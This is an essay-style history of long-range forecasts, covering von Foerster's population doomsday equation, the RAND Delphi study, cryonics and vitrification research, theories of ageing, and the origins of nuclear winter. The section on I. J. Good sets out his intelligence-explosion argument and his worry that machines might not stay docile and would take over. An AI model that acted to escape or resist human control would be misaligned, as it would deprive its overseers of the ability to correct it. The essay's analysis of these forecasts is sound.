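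The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 is Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The forecast had an error of more than five years either way, so the choice of day was a joke, and the infinite population was at least partly one too. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) notes that the three authors did not think the population could really become infinite. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* explained that the forecast depended on people avoiding nuclear war, building a cooperative world society and finding an unlimited supply of food. If all that happened, the authors wrote, their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

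The joke had a serious argument about birth control behind it. Pessimists feared that food would run out, and optimists replied that technology would keep pace. Von Foerster and his colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, but concluded that a sufficient supply made the problem worse, because nothing outside humanity would stop the growth. People would have to stop it themselves, using a mechanism to hold the average family to just above two children, which von Foerster's group called a "peoplo-stat".

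They also claimed that the date was robust, because with the formula and the evidence of his own time Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This argument is weakened by the fact that modern scholars had made the estimates for those periods, often from very little evidence. The formula also fails when run backwards, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as the authors pointed out.

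### When growth left the curve

For three decades the world's population was larger than the formula predicted.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 letter to *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found the population still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. Yet according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), a growing divergence from the formula was evident from the late 1970s.

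Both accounts can be right, because one concerns the size of the population and the other its rate of growth. The formula requires annual growth of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, or about 1.7 per cent in 1970 and 2.1 per cent in 1980. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s, then fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s. By then the population was about 12 per cent larger than the formula predicted, so it did not drop below the predicted size until the mid-1990s.

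The reason was that people had fewer children. The average woman had about five in the early 1960s and a little over two by the 2020s. Food production more than kept up with population, as von Foerster and his colleagues had expected, but parents with access to contraception, more schooling and less fear of losing a child stopped using extra resources to raise larger families. Except in a few countries, above all China, no government had to force them to have fewer children, and the world got most of the way to a peoplo-stat without anyone designing one.

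Demographers had objected to the formula from the start. In 1961 Science printed letters from several critics, including Ansley Coale of Princeton University. Demographers explain growth through birth and death rates and the causes of each, and they expected growth to settle down. The Illinois group thought this approach neglected people's ability to cooperate and enlarge their resources. They answered Coale in the same issue, and in 1962 they published another reply contrasting demographers' "projections", which show what would follow from assumed birth and death rates, with "forecasts" of what will happen. Their main defence, already made in their original paper, was that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations, through several technological revolutions, so it would probably do so for three more.

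Birth rates show why this defence fails. Even in countries with very large families, births have seldom exceeded 50 a year for every thousand people, so such a population would grow by 5 per cent a year if nobody died. The formula requires growth of 5 per cent a year by 2007 and 14 per cent by 2020, which no supply of food could produce. The stated error of 5.5 years didn't cover the possibility that growth would depart from the curve, because it measured how closely past estimates fitted the curve and assumed that the curve would continue.

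In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If population N grows hyperbolically, 1/N falls in a straight line that reaches zero at the singular date. From about 1800 to 2000 the line is nearly straight and would reach zero in 2030, close to the original date. After 2000 the data bend away from it.

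But the hyperbola with a singular date of 2030 begins only around 1700, a shift Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The earlier figures follow a slower curve with a singular date of 3130. That undermines the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I, whose forecasts from these figures would have been wrong by about eleven centuries.

Yakovenko also predicts that the population will peak in 2030 at about 8.23 billion and then decline. He gets this by adding a term to the formula that stops 1/N from reaching zero. The added term puts the peak at the old singular date and makes the decline mirror the rise, so the prediction comes largely from the choice of formula. It already looks doubtful. When 13 November 2026 passed, the world had about 8.3 billion people and was adding roughly 70 million a year. (The World Bank figures that Yakovenko used run slightly lower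 than the United Nations ones.)

It is easy to get a precise date from a curve that fits the data well. *A Compact Mathematical Model* shows that von Foerster and his colleagues could also have announced an "economic doomsday" if they had applied their method to the world's economic output from the year 1 to 1973. The method would have predicted that output would become infinite on Saturday, 23 July 2005.

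### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The doomsday equation describes a feedback loop: more people produce better technology, which supports more people. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the war, described a loop in which machines do the inventing. His paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", is mostly about how the brain might store meanings and how engineers might imitate it. The argument that made it famous takes up one paragraph:

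1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. There would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
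5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 follows from the first two by definition. The argument depends almost entirely on step 4, because a machine that can improve on its designers' work might still improve on it only a little. If the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one 5 per cent better again, then 2.5 per cent, with the gain halving each time, the improvements continue forever but no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink this quickly, and Good gave no evidence about how quickly they would shrink. That depends on whether the machines' ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. It also depends on how much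 of the work is thinking, because even a brilliant design takes time to build and test.

Good gave a reason to expect that crossing a large gap between human intelligence and ultraintelligence would be cheap. Another computing pioneer, B. V. Bowden, had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that engineers could make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. This was a guess, but it answers Bowden, because a machine, unlike a person, can be made larger or faster once somebody knows how to build it.

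The feedback loop that von Foerster described had run for centuries. It ended when prosperity stopped leading people to have more children, a link that few people had been watching. Good's loop does not depend on how many children people want. If machines can invent, a richer society can build more of them, so falling birth rates would not stop this loop, though other limits might.

Good's paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He did not say exactly what people needed saving from, but he was writing less than three years after the Cuban missile crisis. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, because he thought it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He admitted that the value could be negative, because the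 human race might become redundant.

The condition about docility therefore matters a great deal, but it offers less protection than it seems to. A machine's advice on how to control it helps people only if they can trust that advice, which requires the machine to be fairly docile already. Good did not explain how its builders would make it docile.

I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His definition requires a machine to outdo the best human experts at every kind of intellectual work, and by December 2026 machines did so only at some kinds. His guess that the first such machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better, since the leading systems of the 2020s are very large artificial neural networks.

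Good later changed his mind about survival. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), the writer James Barrat quotes an unpublished autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good, writing in the third person, suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He still expected an intelligence explosion but no longer expected the machines to be docile. Vinge built his own account of the singularity on Good's 1965 argument.

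### The RAND Delphi study

Good's opinion was unusual, so a survey that RAND, Kahn's former employer, carried out in 1963 and 1964 is a better guide to what experts in general thought possible. Gordon and Helmer (1964) explained in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* that RAND's advice often concerned the distant future and that there were hardly any tested methods for forecasting it.

They used the Delphi technique, named after the Greek oracle. RAND researchers had noticed that when experts meet in a room, the most vocal person may dominate, and people hate to abandon an opinion in front of their peers. Delphi replaces the meeting with questionnaires. Each expert answers privately, then the researchers send everyone a summary of the answers, with reasons for the unusual ones, and ask again. According to *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016), RAND had earlier studied how to combine the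 predictions of horse-racing tipsters. Unlike fifty-year forecasts, racing predictions can be checked the next day.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these 82, 35 worked at RAND, 7 were RAND consultants and 40 were outsiders, including the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, with an average of 14 or 15 people replying to each one.

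For most developments, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought it had an even chance of happening. They reported the median of these years and the quartiles, the two years that enclose the middle half.

The panel's median estimate was a 10 per cent chance of another major war within ten years. The report's summary puts the chance within 25 years at 25 per cent, but a later passage puts it at 20. Either figure implies a risk of around 1 per cent a year. The experts thought that a war would most probably grow out of a political crisis (45 per cent) or a smaller war already under way (37 per cent). They gave 11 per cent to a war that began inadvertently and only 7 per cent to a surprise attack in calm times. Their estimates of the risk of war had fallen since the first round, in June 1963. They rated a build-up of Western conventional forces highest among measures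 for preventing war.

No such war had happened by 1989, the outcome the panel had thought most likely. This hardly tests the forecast, because someone who had put the chance of war at 1 per cent, or at 40, would also have expected no war. Gordon and Helmer called even a 20 per cent chance "clearly intolerable". They did not ask whether a war would kill everyone.

The question closest to Good's was whether computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. Most of the science panel thought this would not happen for decades, if ever. At least a quarter of the automation panel's first answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then replaced the question with the more precise one of when a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests, printed in English and perhaps with diagrams, and score above 150. The median answer was 1995 in the third round and 1990 in the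 fourth.

This made the question easier to answer but also changed it. A machine could pass an IQ test without being able to design a better machine, and a high score doesn't indicate who is in control. So the median of 1990 doesn't show that RAND's experts shared Good's expectations.

### How the forecasts turned out

Here are some of the panels' final dates, with what had happened by December 2026.

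| Development | Median | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, cheap birth control | 1970 | 1970–1983 | The pill was on sale in the US from 1960 |
| Fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power station |
| Limited control of the weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| Machine with an IQ above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 | No machine could take such a test until the 2020s |
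| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |
| Brain linked to a computer to extend intelligence | 2020 | 1990–never | Implants help some paralysed patients, but do not raise intelligence |

Gordon later listed the panels' successes, including organ transplants, desalination, synthetic proteins and automated translation. The panels did identify many things that people went on to invent, but they were less good at predicting when. The science panel, for example, expected automated translators in the first half of the 1970s, whereas the public did not get good ones until the twenty-first century. The space forecasts were worse. Gordon and Helmer expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people landing on Mars by 2000.

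RAND's experts can be compared directly with the doomsday equation only on population. The panel's median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people. The true figure was 6.1 billion, so the experts were about 16 per cent too low and the equation about 13 per cent too high. The panel also expected about 8 billion in 2100, which *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) described as wrong by about 80 years. But the experts correctly expected growth to slow without famine, which was a much better guide to the years after 2000 than a good fit to past population. They named the acceptance of birth control as the least predictable influence on growth.

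The method had a serious flaw. Experts who saw that they were in a minority moved towards the middle, and the group became more confident without learning anything new about the future. In the third round on the IQ question, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025, which more or less includes the right date. After one more round, the range had narrowed to 1984 to 2000 and no longer included it. Across the panels, feedback typically shrank the range to about five-eighths of its original width. Gordon and Helmer conceded that the procedure still put anonymous social pressure on people, though they thought it milder than the pressure in a meeting.

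The wording of the questions also had a large effect. The science panel's median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs was 2050 in one round, 2000 in the next and 1983 in the last, after the researchers had twice rewritten the question. The researchers followed up only some of the questions on which the panel disagreed, so nobody knows whether opinions on the rest would have converged.

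Gordon and Helmer listed most of these problems themselves. They admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, that people joined and left the panels between rounds, and that experts answered questions outside their fields. They also said that no survey of this kind could anticipate a true surprise. RAND later published a critical analysis that judged Delphi against professional standards for questionnaires and scientific standards for experiments.

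The middle half of the experts' answers spanned, on average, about as many years as remained until the median date. If the median date was 30 years away, those answers ran from about 20 years to about 50. The panels also gave dates by which they were 90 per cent confident the event would have happened, and these were typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance dates. For the IQ machine, that ratio gives a 90 per cent date of about 2011, which was still too early.

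### Ageing and the long coma

The science panel also considered whether drugs could control ageing and extend the human lifespan by 50 years. Gordon and Helmer listed the panel's items in order of median date and placed this one between two items dated 2020, so its median was also about 2020. A 50-year gain would be radical life extension, since adding it to Jeanne Calment's record would give a lifespan of 172. Gordon and Helmer were uneasy about the prospect and included selective life extension in their list of dangers, alongside war and mass unemployment.

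Helmer (1967) was bolder three years later in *Prospects of Technological Progress*. At a conference in Tokyo, he sorted developments by how likely they were to happen by 2000. He called highly intelligent machines that would collaborate with scientists "very probable", and gave control of ageing "a good chance", a lower rating. He offered no new evidence about ageing, and he wrongly thought a permanent Moon colony virtually certain. Bauman noted in 2020 that nobody had yet learned to control ageing. The panel's median date has passed, and nobody has found a drug that extends human life by anything close to 50 years.

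Two panels considered a long artificial coma as a form of time travel. The science panel put it almost at the bottom of its list, after an item dated 2600, and in effect answered "never". The space panel took the idea more seriously, and Gordon and Helmer mentioned such a coma as a conceivable aid to journeys to other stars by 2100. Neither panel considered freezing people who had already died, which a few Americans were by then proposing.

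## 1962 to 1982: immortality becomes an engineering proposal

In 1931 Robert Ettinger, a boy in Detroit, read a magazine story called "The Jameson Satellite". In it, a professor has a rocket put his corpse into orbit, where the cold preserves it until long after the last human has died. Passing cyborgs then move his brain into a robot body. Ettinger grew up to teach physics and mathematics in Michigan, and came to think that human doctors could revive the dead instead. In 1962 he privately printed a short book proposing that people freeze the newly dead and store them until medicine could bring them back, a practice later known as cryonics.

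Doubleday published a longer edition in 1964, after Isaac Asimov vouched for its science. According to Cryonics (2017), a magazine for the movement, Asimov rejected cryonics for himself and was cremated.

### One fact and one assumption

*The Prospect of Immortality* (Ettinger, 1964) discusses the law, religion, economics and manners of a world that freezes its dead, but its central argument rests on one fact and one assumption. The fact is that very low temperatures preserve the dead indefinitely. The assumption, quoted by bheater in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, is that if "civilization endures", medicine should eventually be able to repair almost any damage to the body, including damage from freezing, old age or any other cause of death.

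Extreme cold does nearly stop decay. In November 1966 the Columbia University physicist Gerald Feinberg explained why to readers of Physics Today, in *Physics and Life Prolongation*. The rate of a chemical reaction is proportional to exp(−E/RT), where T is the temperature above absolute zero, R is a constant and E is the energy needed to start the reaction. For a typical biological reaction, cooling from body temperature to about that of liquid nitrogen divides the rate by roughly 10²⁰. Decay that takes one second in a warm body would then take about three trillion years. Dry ice slows the same reaction only about 20,000 times, so a day's decay would take about 60 years.

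For the assumption, Feinberg offered a rule of thumb. Scientists are usually too timid about the future of science, he thought, so a forecaster should assume that people will eventually do everything the known laws of physics allow. A man dying of pneumonia in 1920 gained nothing from penicillin, which came about 20 years later. If doctors could have frozen him safely, they could have thawed and cured him in 1966. (Feinberg credited the reasoning to Ettinger, the French biologist Jean Rostand and Leo Szilard, who had estimated how much heavy hydrogen it would take to kill everyone and had also written a story about freezing.)

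Nobody could freeze a person safely in 1966, but Ettinger argued that this need not matter. He thought a living patient should wait for better methods, but a dead one had nothing to lose by being frozen. He also dismissed the objection that thawing would damage the body, because it would stay frozen until doctors knew how to thaw it safely.

The historian McCray (2015) calls this a version of Pascal's Wager, in which a small chance of an enormous reward justifies a modest stake. A familiar objection is that this reasoning would also justify paying for any other long shot with a large enough prize, so the buyer still has to estimate the chance. Cryonics (1989) published one attempt, an equation by the chemical engineer Dale Warren that multiplies thirteen probabilities. The product is about 25 per cent if each probability is 90 per cent, and about 1 in 8,000 if each is 50 per cent.

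Feinberg's rule also doesn't account for lost information. Even if the laws of physics allow engineers to build any brain they can specify, engineers can't rebuild a particular brain once the evidence of how it was arranged is gone.

### "If civilization endures"

Lepore (2010) points out in *The Iceman* that Ettinger's book came out in the same year as the nuclear-war comedy *Dr. Strangelove*. The condition about civilisation was therefore a real one, and it is stricter than it looks, because liquid nitrogen boils away and somebody has to keep refilling the tanks. A nuclear war that stopped deliveries for a few months would destroy every frozen body, just as human extinction would, even if hundreds of millions of people survived.

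RAND's panel had put the risk of a major war at around 1 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one is about 37 per cent over a century and 13 per cent over two. Some major wars would leave the freezers intact, so these figures understate the frozen bodies' chance of survival, but they show how heavily the proposal depended on avoiding a destructive war.

Ettinger's argument depended on survival, but he didn't estimate its probability. He also expected freezing to make people behave better. In a passage quoted by VICE, he reasoned that people who live for centuries will keep meeting one another, so "All business becomes 'repeat' business" and they no longer benefit from cheating. The last chapter of his book has a section headed "The Long View as Panacea". By the same reasoning, leaders with centuries ahead of them would have more to lose from a war. But people with more to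 lose are also easier to threaten, and Szilard had already described how a country might exploit an enemy's fear of universal death. Longer lives could therefore make either deterrence or blackmail more effective.

Ettinger also expected machines to think. He wrote that the first industrial revolution had replaced muscles and that the second, "now barely beginning", would replace brains. I. J. Good published his argument about an intelligence explosion a year later.

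### Evan Cooper

Also in 1962, Evan Cooper, a member of a Washington reading group, published a parallel book, *Immortality*, under a pseudonym (Duhring, 1962). He started from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that people are not lasting stuff but "patterns that perpetuate themselves". Because the body constantly replaces its material, Cooper inferred that a person is a pattern, and that recording the pattern and rebuilding it elsewhere would continue that person's life. This is mind uploading in outline. The usual difficulty is that if a machine built two copies, both would have the same claim to be the original, but they could not be the same person as each other.

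Cooper also proposed regrowing worn-out parts, as a starfish regrows its arms, and replacing organs one after another. Freezing was a fallback for readers who died before either was possible. The evidence for it was uneven. Cooper repeated a legend that seeds from Egyptian tombs had sprouted after four or five thousand years, but also quoted Audrey Smith, a leading researcher on freezing in London, who found it hard to imagine storing whole frozen animals any time soon.

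Cooper thought that immortality was only "a matter of time and technology", provided that the species avoided total annihilation. This condition was weaker than Ettinger's. If civilisation collapsed and took a thousand years to recover, later scientists might still defeat ageing for people not yet born, as Cooper forecast, but this would not help anyone frozen before the collapse.

Cooper founded the first cryonics organisation, the Life Extension Society, but had left the movement by 1970. His former wife said he left because he was burnt out and had stopped expecting cryonics to work in his lifetime, according to Biostasis' *Ev Cooper's cryonics classic published online*. He disappeared at sea in 1982.

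### The first bodies

Ettinger's final chapter includes a section called "Beginning of the Freezer Era – 1964?". According to Lepore, the first freezing, in 1966, went badly, and the body was buried within months.

The second was James Bedford, a psychology professor who died of cancer in January 1967, aged 73. Robert Nelson, a former television repairman who was president of the Cryonics Society of California, froze him with the help of two doctors. Others followed, mostly through small societies that relied on relatives to keep paying. When the relatives stopped paying, the supply of liquid nitrogen ended. Nelson let several bodies thaw, and in 1981 a court ordered him and an undertaker to pay $800,000 to the families. He told the court that "the society ran out of money" and of people to help.

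Bedford is the only person frozen before 1974 whose body is still in storage, bheater reports, because the companies holding the others failed. His body survived because his family kept control of it, moved it from one company to another, and for some years looked after it themselves before the organisation now called Alcor took it over. When staff opened the container in 1991, they found unmelted ice from 1967 on the body, good evidence that it had never warmed to 0 °C. The body is now in Arizona. Wait But Why's *Why Cryonics Makes Sense* (2016) reported that over 300 people were in storage by then. This is a tiny fraction of the more than 50 million who die each year, and far from the national programme that Ettinger had called inevitable.

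### Ice, glass and memory

The stored bodies may no longer contain anything worth reviving. When tissue freezes slowly, ice forms first between the cells. The unfrozen water there becomes saltier and draws water out of the cells, which shrink. The growing crystals also push the cells apart and tear their connections. According to Lepore, the scientific consensus is that a thawed corpse is "mush" and would still be a cadaver even if somebody repaired its cells.

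Biologists had already revived cells from deep cold, but whole mammals only from mild cold. In 1949 three British biologists found that fowl sperm could survive at −79 °C if they first added glycerol. Audrey Smith and others cooled hamsters to about −2 °C, until half the water in their bodies had frozen, and about half of the animals recovered and lived a normal lifespan. Nobody could keep them in that state for more than about an hour. In 1955 Smith's group took rats trained in a maze and chilled them to just above freezing for an hour or two, with no heartbeat and no detectable brain activity. After warming, the rats still knew their way through the maze. Memory therefore can't depend on continuous electrical activity, so it must be stored as some lasting physical change in the brain.

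The main reply to the objection depends on this result. Defending cryonics, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1994) argued that its feasibility depends on whether the structure that holds memory and personality survives in some recoverable form. If freezing snaps a connection between two nerve cells, but the broken ends lie close together and match, a sufficiently skilled repairer could work out what had joined to what. But if two different brains would end up as the same debris, nobody could tell which one it had been, and the person is gone. Merkle relied on repair by molecular machines of the kind that K. Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. Best credits Drexler with persuading many more people to take cryonics seriously.

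This reply depends on the fine structure of the brain still being there, which people can check now with microscopes. It can still sound like a way to avoid refutation, since no failure to revive anybody today would count against it.

Since about 2000, cryonics organisations have tried to avoid ice altogether. In vitrification, technicians replace much of the water in the tissue with protective chemicals, so that the tissue hardens into a glass instead of crystallising. But the chemicals are poisonous at the strength required. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, used a 59 per cent solution on slices of mouse hippocampus, a region essential to forming memories. They stored the vitrified slices for up to a week and then rewarmed them. The cells fired and signalled to one another again. Connections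 between cells still strengthened after repeated stimulation, which most neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. In one pathway they strengthened by 38 per cent, against 58 per cent in untreated slices, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Whole mouse brains were harder to preserve. Only about one attempt in three gave usable tissue, and the brains lost around 30 per cent of their mass through dehydration. The team did not revive any mice. They sliced the brains after rewarming and could observe the slices only for hours, because brain slices normally deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours. German and colleagues warn that the method is near its size limit. A human brain weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse's, and heat would take roughly 200 times as long to leave it, giving ice far more time to form.

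Vitrification has also preserved a learned response in a whole animal, the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The worm has about 300 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* recounts that the worms kept what they had learned after storage and revival. One of the paper's authors did the experiment, and nobody else has repeated it.

The mice were healthy when the experiments began, whereas cryonics patients are usually old and ill, and have already died when treatment starts. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes a more realistic case from 2026, the brain of a man who had been short of oxygen for two days before he died and was treated three hours after his death. Researchers examined small samples that had been stored cold for four years. The tissue had shrunk severely, but they saw no obvious ice damage and could identify synapses, the junctions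 between nerve cells. Small samples cool much faster than a whole brain, so this is weak evidence about how well the middle of a whole brain would be preserved.

The American company Nectome took another approach, giving up the brain's viability to preserve its structure. According to Future Timeline (2026), the team flushed the blood from pigs' brains shortly after cardiac arrest, then added chemical fixatives, followed by protective chemicals for cold storage. The synapses and membranes survived in fine detail. But the fixatives bind proteins together, so warming such a brain could not restart it. The person's only hope would be molecular repair or uploading. The team also found that the process must begin within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, before clotting blocks the vessels, according to a press report quoted in *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026). Few deaths allow such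 a prompt start except physician-assisted ones, for which Nectome designed the procedure. Starting before the heart stops would help, but no country allows it, according to an epocrates report on a survey of doctors. In that survey, 44 per cent supported it for unconscious patients who had chosen assisted dying, and 29 per cent opposed it.

Even if the structure survives, it may not contain the memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists on this question. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between nerve cells and in the strength of those connections, but respondents disagreed about how fine a level of detail matters. Their median estimate was 41 per cent for the probability that a perfectly preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at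 least some memories, and 40 per cent for the probability that a working computer emulation could be built from it. They expected the first human emulation in about 2125.

The median of 41 per cent falls between two clusters of answers, one around 10 per cent and the other around 75 per cent. The figure is also conditional on flawless preservation, so a customer would have to multiply it by the chances of being preserved that well, of staying in storage and of somebody later doing the work. Memory specialists gave a lower median (30 per cent) than general neuroscientists (50 per cent), though the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied, and one of the three authors works for a foundation that promotes preservation. Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the claim that neuroscientists regard the whole idea as absurd.

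### Two theories of ageing

Reviving Bedford would mean undoing his cancer, his freezing and 73 years of ageing. Ageing looked more manageable in the 1960s than it does now, because two new theories each suggested that it might have a single main cause.

Denham Harman, an American chemist who had retrained as a doctor, published the first in 1956. X-rays were known to harm cells partly by creating free radicals, fragments of molecules with an unpaired electron that react with almost anything nearby. Harman reasoned that cells must also produce free radicals whenever they use oxygen, and proposed that ageing is the accumulated result of this slow, internal version of radiation damage. The theory suggested a treatment, because chemists already knew of substances, called antioxidants, that neutralise free radicals. When Harman fed some of them to mice, several increased the animals' average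 lifespan but hardly changed the maximum, which suggests that they prevented some early deaths without slowing ageing. A 2012 Cochrane review of 78 human trials of antioxidant supplements, with nearly 300,000 participants, found no reduction in deaths.

The second theory began with an experiment that Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead reported in 1961. Biologists then believed that cells in a dish could divide forever, largely because Alexis Carrel's laboratory had apparently kept chicken cells dividing for 34 years. Hayflick and Moorhead found that normal human cells divided about 50 times and stopped. To test whether the culture conditions were the cause, they mixed male cells that had already divided many times with younger female cells. The male cells died out while the female cells kept dividing in the same dish. Cells that Hayflick froze partway through resumed dividing after thawing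 and completed roughly the number of divisions they had left.

Optimists thought this limit on cell division might be overcome. In the early 1970s the Soviet biologist Alexei Olovnikov proposed that cells reach it because telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shorten at each division. Calvin Harley, Bruce Futcher and Carol Greider showed in 1990 that telomeres do shorten in ageing human cells, and in 1998 Andrea Bodnar and colleagues got cells past the usual limit by giving them an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. But it is not clear that people die because their cells run out of divisions. Fifty doublings of one cell would produce about 10¹⁵ cells, some 30 times as many as in a human body. Cancer cells escape the limit, so removing it everywhere might also be dangerous.

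### Forecasts of longer life

These theories encouraged people to predict when science would extend life. In 1969 Alex Comfort, a British gerontologist, predicted that by 1990 scientists would have a tested way of slowing human ageing that added about 20 per cent to the lifespan. They had no such method in 1990, and still had none in 2026. RAND's science panel made a less cautious forecast, that drugs would add 50 years to the lifespan by about 2020, which also failed.

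According to the jacket of the 1965 British edition of Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*, the damage from freezing and unfreezing "will soon be overcome". As of 2026, researchers can vitrify a rat's kidney and transplant it successfully, but nobody has revived a whole mammal from the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

Other forecasters chose dates that are still in the future. According to Silverstein's *Conquista da morte*, Arthur C. Clarke predicted in 1962 that immortality would be achieved by 2100. Feinberg predicted that within 200 years, by 2166, people would achieve anything they could already imagine.

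Meanwhile old people did start to live longer, for reasons that had little to do with either theory. An American aged 65 could expect to live fewer than 15 more years in 1965 and about 19.5 more in 2023, mainly because fewer people were dying of heart disease and strokes.

### The immortalists

The novelist Alan Harrington demanded an end to death in *The Immortalist* (1969), which opens with the sentence "Death is an imposition on the human race, and no longer acceptable." He argued that the fear of death lay behind religion and much of human cruelty, and that people had always dealt with it by consoling themselves. He wanted them instead to spend the money, hire the scientists and "hunt down death like an outlaw". Ettinger also liked to be called an immortalist, according to History News Network's *Robert Ettinger, father of cryogenics, dies at the age of 92*, since freezing was only one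 means of achieving immortality.

Harrington made a moral case that did not depend on the science being nearly ready. If ageing is bad and research might defeat it, the research is worth funding even if it is unlikely to succeed. The obvious objection in 1969 was overpopulation. The world then had about 33 births and 13 deaths a year for every thousand people, so its population was growing by 2 per cent a year and would double in 35 years. With no deaths, it would have doubled in 21. Population growth depends much more on births than on deaths, however. If every couple had two children and nobody died, each generation would add the same number of people as the last, so the population would keep growing forever, but steadily instead of exponentially.

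Ettinger had moved on from repairing people to redesigning them. In *Man into Superman*, Ettinger (1972) foresaw a "discontinuity in history", with mortality and humanity on one side and immortality and "transhumanity" on the other. This is an early statement of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits. It resembles von Neumann's remark about a singularity in history, except that Ettinger expected the break to come from changes to people.

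F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-American novelist who taught in New York, turned the same hope into a kind of politics. *Up-Wingers* (1973) argued that left and right were both quarrelling over how to live within old limits, including death, when they should be trying to abolish them. He later changed his name to FM-2030, partly because he expected to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030 and thought that by then everyone would have an excellent chance of living for ever. He died of pancreatic cancer in 2000, aged 69, and Alcor has his body.

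Timothy Leary, the former Harvard psychologist famous for promoting LSD, summed up these hopes in a 1970s slogan: SMI²LE, for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. The three parts were meant to support one another. In theory, space settlements would solve the overpopulation problem by giving immortal people somewhere to live, long lives would make long voyages worthwhile, and more intelligent people would be better at arranging both. But each part depended on the others being well under way, and Leary did not explain which would come first or who would pay. He also wanted to increase human intelligence, and did not share Good's expectation that machines would take over the inventing.

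Leary arranged to have himself frozen, then changed his mind shortly before he died in 1996. The following year a rocket carried a few grams of his ashes into orbit.

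## 1979 to 1996: nuclear winter and the value of the human future

The immortalists all assumed that civilisation would survive to carry out their plans. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, counted close to 50,000 nuclear weapons in the American and Soviet arsenals. Fallout from these weapons would probably leave survivors, for the reasons Arnold had given in 1950. But in 1982 two atmospheric chemists noticed another way a nuclear war could kill people far from any target.

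### From fires to famine

Paul Crutzen and John Birks set out to study ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Very large nuclear fireballs rise high enough to destroy some of it. But both superpowers had been replacing their biggest bombs with larger numbers of smaller ones, and Crutzen and Birks calculated that these would do little damage to the ozone. The social scientist Brian Martin writes in *Nuclear winter* (1988) that they then happened to think about smoke. A quick calculation showed that smoke from burning forests and cities could block much of the sunlight.

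The heat from a nuclear explosion sets fire to buildings kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines. If there is plenty to burn and little wind, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives a column of smoke upwards. Plastics and oil produce the most soot.

How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. No rain falls in the stratosphere, which begins roughly ten kilometres up, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight also warms the black particles, which warm the air around them, so the smoke can go on rising after the fires are out.

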